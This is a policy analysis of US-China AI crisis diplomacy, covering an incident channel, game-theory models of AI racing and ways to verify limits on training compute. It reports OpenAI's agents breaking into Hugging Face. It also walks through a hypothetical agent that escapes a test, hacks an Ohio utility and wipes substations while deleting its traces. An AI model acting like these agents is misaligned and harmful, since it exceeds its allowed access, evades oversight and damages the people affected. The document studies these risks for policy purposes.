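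One side's spoken summary is a weak basis for a military rule. An officer needs to know whether "involved" means that a person chose the target, approved the software's choice or only had a chance to stop it. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and a joint text with even one worked example would be more useful than another general promise.

### How do the American and Chinese texts compare?

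Both governments published lists of what they had agreed in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), both sides also said they would speed up work on military crisis communication.

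| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | They agreed to establish an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish a bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
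| Military crises | Work on communication will speed up | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" |

The two accounts are very close in substance, which is encouraging because governments often describe the same summit differently. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said that Xi had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list still calls it AI. A diplomat can tolerate that difference, but a duty officer in Beijing who received an American warning of an "SI incident" at three in the morning might think that a laboratory had lost control of a superintelligence.

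The two sides may also have different incidents in mind. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi speaks of jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which suggests a person doing something wrong. A channel only for misuse might have missed the clearest case so far, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone misusing them.

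### What is still undefined?

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the two governments would tell each other. A low threshold would overwhelm operators with reports of ordinary hacking, while a high one might leave officials arguing through the first hours of a crisis about whether they had reached it. It is also unclear who would have to notify whom when an attack involves several countries. Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so a criminal in a third country could use a Chinese model on American chips to attack a Japanese port.

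The public announcements also did not specify who would staff the channel. Bessent and He Lifeng run economic policy, and neither commands the forces that would respond to an attack. A warning sent to an economic ministry would have to pass through several offices before it reached a general, but AI companies might hesitate to report to a military headquarters. The incident channel would also overlap with the planned military memorandum. A runaway agent in a naval logistics network would fall under both, and each office might assume that the other was dealing with it.

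It is hard to decide when a deadline for warning the other side should start. If it starts when a government has confirmed the cause, a slow investigation gives that government more time, and OpenAI took a week to find out that its own agents were responsible. If it starts at the first suspicion, many warnings will be false. One solution would be to require a short notice within hours and a fuller report later. The notice wouldn't admit responsibility, and it could say that the sender doesn't yet know the cause. The two sides would also have to decide what happens after the report, including whether the victim may question the company's engineers and who pays for the damage.

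Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) emphasize acquiring a "habit of talking" in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a California nonprofit. They wrote just before the White House published its list, when the summit seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement. The Cold War record supports their emphasis. Officers who had met every year since 1972 knew whom to call and which explanations were plausible. The institute also has a project, CATALINK, to build a global crisis communication system that would keep working during a conflict.

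Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modeled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They think such talks last when they are regular and narrow and both sides see some use in them. The maritime talks are a modest precedent, since they did not prevent the 2001 collision near Hainan and were among the meetings that China cancelled in 2022.

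Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against asking for too much at this stage. It rejects a proposal to use the dialogue to limit AI development, and it considers the analyst Paul Triolo's idea of agreed red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft too ambitious for the next phase. That is probably right about red lines, which restrict what a government may do. But the channel will hardly work without a short list of events that each side must report. Such a list would require governments to disclose accidents without restricting anything they do now.

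### A case: a Chinese agent in an American power grid

In a hypothetical crisis, a Chinese company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on chips it rents in Malaysia. The agent escapes from the test and enters the network of a power company in Ohio. While deleting traces of the intrusion, it wipes the computers that control several substations, and 300,000 homes lose electricity in January. Chinese warships happen to be exercising near Taiwan. American investigators follow the traffic to Malaysia and from there to the Chinese company's accounts. They have been looking for Chinese hackers in American utilities since they found the group known as Volt Typhoon there.

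Washington's first message should give the time and nature of the damage and list the accounts and addresses the intruder used. It should ask Beijing to find and stop the agent and set a time for a reply. It should also say what American forces are doing and not doing, as Johnson's message about the *Liberty* did. Some officials will oppose sending any of this. The list of accounts would show Beijing how much American intelligence can see, and if the blackout was an attack, the attackers would learn from the message how well it had worked. These officials may prefer to watch the intruder quietly for a day or two. But during that time, a commander in the Pacific might act on the belief that a war has started.

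In Beijing, nobody in government has heard of the test. The company may not have noticed that its agent is missing, or an engineer may have noticed and be afraid to say so. A denial would be the natural reply but also the worst, because the government would have to retract it later. It would do better to reply that it has received the message, is looking into it and will answer again by a fixed hour. If the duty officer has standing permission to send that reply, he doesn't need to wake senior officials first.

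Once Beijing has found the agent, it has to prove that nobody ordered the attack. Stopping the agent would limit the damage but prove little, because a government that had launched the attack could stop it too. The company's logs would be better evidence, especially if Washington had received a digital fingerprint of them at the start. This is a short code computed from a file, and any later change to the file would produce a different code. A matching code would show that nobody had edited the logs since then, but not that they were accurate to begin with. The most convincing step might be to tell the Americans how to find and remove every copy of the agent. An innocent government would lose little by doing this, while an attacker would be giving up access it might want in a war.

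Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose American officials first put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40 per cent. They think an innocent Chinese government would promptly offer help only 60 per cent of the time, because it might not yet know what had happened, and a guilty one 30 per cent of the time, to stall.

| What Beijing does | Estimated chance that the attack was deliberate |
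|---|---|
| Stays silent | 54 per cent |
| Promptly offers help | 25 per cent |
| Offers help, then gives full removal instructions | 4 per cent |
| Offers help, then fails to give them | 60 per cent |

The last two rows assume that an innocent government could supply the instructions 80 per cent of the time and that a guilty one would do so only 10 per cent. If Beijing makes an offer and doesn't follow through, it looks worse than if it had said nothing, so a cautious official who doubts that the company can deliver may decide to wait.

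There are less respectable reasons for silence. The November rule on remote access may have required the data centre in Malaysia to have an American licence, which it didn't have, so the company could lose its computing. Ministers might fear that Washington would use the admission to justify new sanctions. Worst of all, the logs might show that the agent got into the power company through a hole that Chinese intelligence had made years earlier. The blackout would still be an accident, but Beijing could not prove it without admitting to the earlier intrusion. It would be strongly tempted to edit the logs or blame a criminal gang.

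American officials could be dishonest too, by claiming to be certain before they were or by hiding that the power company had ignored security warnings. The United States could reduce Beijing's fear of confessing by promising not to use a notification as grounds for sanctions, while staying free to act on whatever its own investigators found. That promise would give up some leverage and let careless companies face lighter penalties, but it would be worth making if it brought an honest answer in six hours.

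While it waits, Washington should disconnect what it can and keep its forces from doing anything that looks like retaliation. It should also call the Chinese defence ministry, because whoever answers the AI channel is not responsible for the warships near Taiwan. If one Chinese office calls the blackout an accident and the other doesn't answer, American commanders will probably pay more attention to the unanswered call than to the explanation.

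## When would rivals agree to limit advanced AI?

Unlike an incident channel, a limit restricts what AI each government can build, so a government will accept one only if it expects to be better off when both sides hold back. In simple models of the race, this happens when both governments fear a shared disaster more than they value a better chance of coming first, and each is fairly confident that the other will keep to the deal. Washington and Beijing have given little public sign that they meet these conditions, though they agree on more than their speeches suggest.

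### A race that both would rather avoid

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risks. The first to build AGI receives a benefit, A, and the other, which can still adopt the technology later, receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country also imposes a harm, c, on both, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

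Suppose that A is 100, B is 20, c is 10 and x is 25 per cent. The table gives the American result first and the Chinese result second:

| | China keeps to baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps to baseline** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **United States accelerates** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 70 by accelerating and 60 by holding back too. If China accelerates, the United States gets 50 by accelerating and 30 by holding back. It therefore accelerates whatever it expects China to do. China reasons the same way, so both get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

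Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the 25-point increase is worth 20, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) in general. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 20, but if c is above 20, neither country gains by accelerating while the other remains cautious.

Even then, restraint is not certain. With c at 30, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by also holding back and 50 by accelerating. But if its rival accelerates, it gets 30 by joining in and only 10 by holding back, since it faces the danger either way. Each country should therefore hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other will. If c were 60, a one-third chance would be enough.

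Both governments also have to recognize the danger. If American leaders estimate c at 30 and Chinese leaders estimate it at 10, China will accelerate whatever the United States does, and the United States, expecting this, will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the two countries to share information until each knows how the other assesses the risk.

The payoffs for coming second matter as much as the danger. A country that expected a payoff of 60 from adopting someone else's AGI would value a better chance of coming first at only 10. China emphasizes using AI widely, so it may be easier to restrain than a government that cares only about developing the most advanced AI.

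In the model, the two countries are equals, which hides a serious obstacle to agreement. Suppose a freeze left the United States with a 70 per cent chance of coming first. China would expect a payoff of 44 from the freeze. If it thought it would have an even chance in an open race, it would expect 50 from racing, even with c at 10. The United States would probably have to offer China something besides the limit itself, such as better access to chips.

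### What changes when the choice is repeated?

Governments can revise their choices every year. This repetition can discourage cheating, but not if everyone knows which round is the last. Each country would cheat in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

AGI would also end the contest, but nobody knows when it will arrive. Abraham and colleagues assume that every round has the same chance of producing AGI and that the countries benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. They consider a "grim trigger" agreement, in which both countries hold back unless one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently.

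This example uses the figures in the table and assumes that ordinary AI brings the same benefit at any pace. A country that cheats improves its chance of coming first for only one round, but both countries then face the extra danger until AGI arrives. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI, the cheat gains 2 from the advantage and loses 10 from the danger, so restraint holds. If the chance is 80 per cent, it gains 16 and still loses 10, so it is better off cheating. The gain and loss are equal at 50 per cent.

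Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma today might therefore be able to restrain each other for years, only for their agreement to fail at a bad time, as AGI came close. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic could also weaken an agreement even if relations between the two governments did not change.

Earnings along the way could make restraint easier or harder. Holding back costs less if customers pay more for carefully tested AI, but governments will find restraint harder to defend at home if the reckless developer wins the customers. Slow detection also makes restraint harder to sustain. At a 10 per cent chance per round, a country that could cheat for seven rounds before its rival noticed would do better by cheating.

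### Weapons and first strikes

Root begins with a harsher choice, between cooperation and sabotage. Economic growth would be highest if the United States and China cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the motive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

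Repetition can help in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes matters worse in Root's. One likely reason is that a grim trigger depends on the threat of retaliation, and a weapon that could disarm a rival would remove that threat. A country that expects an attack before the next round also has little reason to be patient.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that such a weapon meant the side that came second would lose 100 instead of gaining 20. A better chance of coming first would then be worth 50, so the shared danger would have to exceed 50, rather than 20, before restraint could hold. Fearon's argument that nuclear forces would survive AGI is therefore also a reason to think limits are possible, as long as leaders believe those forces would survive.

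In Root's model, rivals can cooperate because they share risks that build up over time, including misuse, proliferation and loss of control. Even this cooperation supports nonproliferation, which two leading powers can accept more easily than limits on their own programmes.

### Could a worse disaster fail to stop anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race to deploy AGI, the size of the possible disaster may make no difference to how careful governments are.

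Suppose that working AGI is worth 30 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, there is an 80 per cent chance that the AGI is safe, and a disaster would do 100 worth of damage to each country. Deploying first has an expected value of −6, which is 24 from the expected benefit of working AGI, minus 20 for the risk of disaster and 10 for deployment. Letting the rival deploy first has an expected value of −20, because the country would still face a 20 per cent chance of disaster. The country therefore deploys first, even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival does so.

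Now suppose that the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. Deploying first is worth −186 and deploying second −200, so the country still prefers to go first, by the same margin of 14. Tan calls the range of prizes that produce this behaviour the "suicide region". It runs from 12.5 to 37.5 in the first case and from 12.5 to 262.5 in the second.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares only deploying first with letting the rival deploy first. Tan deliberately leaves out the case where neither deploys and each gets zero, because the model concerns a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The same applies in Abraham and colleagues' model once the rival has accelerated, because the danger then exists whatever a country does.

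Fear of a disaster can do much to persuade a country to wait, but only if its rival might wait too. If each country has an even chance of being first when both try to deploy, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100, a country should wait if it thinks there is at least a 54 per cent chance that its rival will. If the loss would be 1,000, a 4 per cent chance is enough.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the race to a stag hunt. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each hunts the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. If disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, mutual restraint can hold whenever the risk of disaster is above 10 per cent.

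The post correctly adds that this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose. But fear of losing makes restraint more fragile, because a country needs to be more confident that its rival will also hold back. With a 20 per cent risk of disaster, it would need to be 44 per cent confident if losing were as bad as winning was good, and 62 per cent confident if losing were three times as bad.

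Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. In the first example, guaranteeing the runner-up 40 per cent of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy too early. Tan suggests a treaty that shares the proceeds, though the winner would have to keep its word after it no longer needed to. Another suggestion is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit would be twice the disaster's cost to one country, which Tan admits nobody could pay. A smaller one might still restrain a company, but no authority could collect it from Washington or Beijing.

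The most troubling part of Tan's paper concerns developers who think they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a country believes that its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, that difference adds 100 units to the value of going first. In this case, a larger danger speeds up the race, and both sides can believe they are acting responsibly. Tan notes that the heads of several leading AI companies have justified their work in much this way. A serious accident would therefore not necessarily bring the two governments together, because each might conclude that the other could not be trusted with the technology.

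### Would it be easier to limit the weapons?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that rivals could limit AI itself even if they wanted to. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the host country's army. To check an AI model, they might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

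They would rather make military AI easier to recognise. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their long-range nuclear missiles in much the same way as the rockets that launched satellites. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space agencies kept their rockets above ground and designed them to carry heavy loads. Anyone with a satellite could then tell the two apart, although neither government had made the change for arms control.

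Vaynman and Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to deliberately create similar differences. Members could require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and make decisions in a way people can follow. Allies would have to adopt the same rules to buy this AI. Companies might join because armed forces are valuable customers and exclusion could be expensive. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.

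The cartel would be a poor way to limit AGI. Its members could train any model they liked for civilian use, and a sufficiently general model could plan a military campaign without further training. The separation between civilian and military use is already breaking down, since American forces reportedly used Anthropic's commercial model Claude in the war with Iran. Chinese developers also release models that anyone can download and adapt, whether or not the models carry a watermark.

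Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their proposed cartel requires that no state can keep a secret lead for long or gain much from it, and that the first to reach AGI cannot eliminate its rivals. The cartel would therefore work best if AGI did not give a decisive advantage, in which case a preventive war would be unlikely anyway. It could still help with the smaller problem of identifying AI-enabled weapons. Commanders who can tell a military drone from a commercial one are less likely to fire on the wrong one, and governments that can count each other's AI-enabled weapons have a better chance of limiting them later.

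### Where do American and Chinese interests overlap?

Michael Chase and William Marcellino examined the incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation in each of the five problems that Mitre and Predd identified. They conclude that some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid outcomes that neither wants, including an accidental war. They do not expect it to happen by itself, and call for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" (quoted in a RAND newsletter) to begin at once.

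The game models suggest that, of the five problems, rivals have the most room to agree on those that threaten both countries and give neither an advantage over the other. An amateur using AI to make a pathogen is one example, and an AI escaping its developer's control is another. Measures against these problems reduce the shared danger without deciding which country comes first. A wonder weapon is the hardest case, because most of its value to one country comes from the other not having it. A broad shift in economic power falls in between, since both countries could grow richer while still worrying about which was growing faster.

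Rivals that agree completely about a danger could still spend years negotiating limits, because the same rule can burden one side more than the other. The United States and China could agree not to release models that help people make biological weapons, and both would be safer. But the rule would hurt Chinese companies more, because they rely on free downloads to win users, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to models they keep on their own computers. The effect of a limit on training compute would depend on its design. A cap at today's highest level would leave China room to catch up, while an equal percentage cut for both countries would preserve the American lead.

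### What do the governments say they want?

On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that governments had to handle AI's dangers with care, but that the United States would oppose rules that held AI back, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI security risks. EconoTimes reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism.

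In terms of Abraham and colleagues' model, Trump talks like a leader who thinks the shared danger is real but smaller than the benefits of moving fast, while Xi talks like one who would hold back if the United States did. But China is behind, so it has an obvious reason to favour rules that slow the United States, and Xi's statements don't commit China to anything. He has not said which Chinese projects he would stop, or which American projects would have to stop in return.

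Trump's position may also be less absolute than it sounds. He rejected global regulation of "SI", which in American official usage now means AI of any kind. A narrow agreement with Beijing would not be global, and it could leave most AI unrestricted if, for example, it only barred AI systems from designing their successors without human approval. His agreement with Xi on human involvement in major military action shows that he will accept some restraints if he negotiates them himself and they place little burden on American companies, but there is no public evidence that he would accept one that burdened them heavily.

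Britain is trying a broader approach. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

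The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Xi already uses the phrase "human control." Washington would be harder to persuade, because a compact among the whole G20 looks much more like the global regulation that Trump opposes. As described so far, the compact would not cap anyone's AI or reduce the incentive to be first. Its most useful parts are probably disclosure and independent checks. If American and Chinese officials had to examine the same incidents and test results, they might come closer to agreeing on how great the danger is. Without such agreement, neither country has much reason to expect the other to hold back.

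## Could limits on advanced AI be verified and enforced?

Two governments that wanted to limit AI would still each have to detect cheating by the other and decide how to respond. They could probably verify a limit on very large training runs, because these need thousands of specialised chips that someone has to make, house and power. Ruling out a hidden, medium-sized computing site would be much harder, and verifying a ban on research would be harder still. Most countries would have much to fear from enforcement, but the most credible punishment for the United States or China may be a resumption of the AI race.

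### What can inspectors count?

Advanced AI chips are easiest to track from the factory because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories involved.

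Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research group, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the rest, but they think roughly a million could remain untraced.

Satellites can find the larger data centres. Proposals usually measure chips in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. The coolers for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. Electricity records are less revealing, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency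 mines also draw steady power day and night.

Those results apply to owners who are not hiding anything. If a state tried to conceal a site, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. One suggested hiding place is the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) find that power and cooling for 100,000 chips would be manageable there, but repairs would not. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips was interrupted about every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, an underwater run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and nobody would be there to replace a cable. Teague and colleagues think a violator would more likely choose an underground site or one disguised as a factory.

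Inspectors would have far less evidence about the other ingredients of AI. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, a better algorithm may be a few lines of code, and a small research team's office looks like any other.

### What would the draft agreement require?

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they fear it would escape control and kill everyone. They accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty.

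The treaty's main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to disclose their code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek's V3, from late 2024, which took about three times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

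Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network would have to keep them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of training time with the evidence on detection.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the banned threshold | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|
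| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Very likely, though a state might hide it |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Usually, if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Doubtful |
| 100 | 4 months | Very difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Hardly ever |

The treaty would therefore cover many sites that satellites cannot find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a banned training run in less than two weeks. National authorities could look for such clusters with sales records, compulsory declarations and police searches, but these methods would be little help if the government itself was cheating.

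At declared sites, inspectors would watch the chips continuously. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. They could also require slow cables between the chips, because chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, though labour-intensive. It also cites a judgement that the strictest audits, which are meant to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

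Governments could practise some verification methods without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying them out through export controls. For example, an exporter could ask a customer to return particular chips at short notice. A customer who had smuggled those chips elsewhere could not do so.

A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and propose changes to the rules. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee it and act only by consensus. This is a serious weakness because inspectors would need the Council's approval to visit a suspected secret site, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country cannot refuse such a visit, known as a challenge inspection, though no member has ever requested one.

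### Would inspection give away secrets?

Vaynman and Volpe objected that inspecting AI could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan could cause leaks, but think safeguards could limit them. Inspectors would be barred from removing data or storage devices from a training site, and owners would log what the inspectors looked at. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Approved training runs would also have to use methods from a published list, so their code should contain few new ideas.

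These safeguards are incomplete. The technical body would have to give Washington and Beijing everything it learned, so a company would in effect be trusting both countries' intelligence services. The exceptions for sensitive sites would also weaken inspection where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how keeping inspectors outside a factory can protect its secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them, but they did not go into the factories.

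The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The treaty had removed a whole class of weapons, but when the dispute began there were no inspectors left to help settle it.

Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory could work at the gate because missiles had to leave on large vehicles. AI inspectors would need to go inside, since a trained model can be sent out over a cable. They could learn something from outside by measuring power use, heat and network traffic, but Scher and colleagues think they would probably also need access to the chips. That would bring them much closer to the owner's secrets than the inspectors at Votkinsk were.

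### Would better algorithms make the thresholds obsolete?

The computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, two years from now a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take nine times as much computation today. After about two and a half years, a single H100 could do the work that today takes 16, the number an owner may keep unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or around two years' progress at once.

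Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. Thresholds cannot keep falling for long before they apply to ordinary computers, so the draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient. The ban would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

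This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the treaty depend on the activity that inspectors are least able to see.

### Could governments verify a ban on research?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), by the draft's first author, lists 28 methods that could help to find secret projects, monitor declared organisations and chips, or keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

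Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to uncover secret projects. Governments could offer informants money and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. In declared laboratories, an AI system could read all the code and alert a human inspector only when something looked like banned research.

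Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would need many more chips to get the full benefit. If it tried to use a monitored data centre, inspectors would detect the new method.

Several things would help a ban work. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and most researchers obey the law. Scher guesses that making the work illegal would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this speculative. If efficiency gains slowed to a tenth of their old pace, computing requirements would take ten years rather than one to fall by two-thirds, and the thresholds would last much longer.

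According to the paper, large gaps remain. About half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work needing fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find such small clusters. The hardest problem is a secret data centre, which could be used to run experiments. If AI systems could also do the research, a project would need very few people, so there would be almost nobody to interview or to become an informant. Monitoring what people ask AI models to do would help only if it covered nearly every cluster, because running a model takes few chips.

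AI systems already do a good deal of the AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty in 2025, they thought inspectors could concentrate on new training because existing models did not seem able to advance the research much on their own. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control how people use existing models, including those anyone can already download.

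### How long would a country have to respond?

Detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how growing compute could use up that time even if both countries kept their promises.

Gan imagines two countries that agree to pause AI development for 36 months when one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly carried on, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower at first gets about four-fifths of its progress by copying the leader, and has less to copy as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A secret project begun a year into the pause would therefore need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one begun after two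 years would need 5.7.

Enforcement also depends on whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for mutual restraint and 1 for an open race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time. If the rival detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries get 1. Cheating is no better than restraint if the chance of timely detection is at least about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.

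At the start of the pause, that much monitoring costs each country 0.86. Less time to respond means that inspectors must find violations faster, which costs more. When a cheat needs only 6.9 months to catch up, monitoring costs 1.5, which is all that either country gains by cooperating instead of racing. In the example, this happens at month 18.9. Other assumptions move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation holds |
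|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| It takes two months to restart a paused programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan assumes that matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which gives both countries more to lose by breaking it. The 31.8-month figure comes from halving the cost of monitoring alone. Adding safety research would not extend it, because by then a secret project would need longer to catch up than the pause has left, and the model no longer applies.

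These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring costs are also illustrative. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that restarting fully restores a country's position. It gives the leader's own breakout a fixed 12-month window and leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in. It also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the simulation the original leader would still reach the most advanced AI first.

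In this model, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would also leave a country that did cheat with a 68 per cent chance of success. Cutting that to 10 per cent would require about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would be willing to pay for, even on the first day.

The general argument is more convincing than the dates. If countries keep building data centres during a pause, they could break out faster, and a fixed inspection schedule will eventually be too slow. The draft treaty partially remedies this by letting the Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. In Gan's model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing.

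### Could enforcement cause the war?

Under the draft, a country suspected of cheating would first have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Other members could restrict trade and assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, or sooner in an emergency, a member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", even against a country that had never signed. These include sabotaging an AI project by cyberattack, seizing its chips and bombing its hardware.

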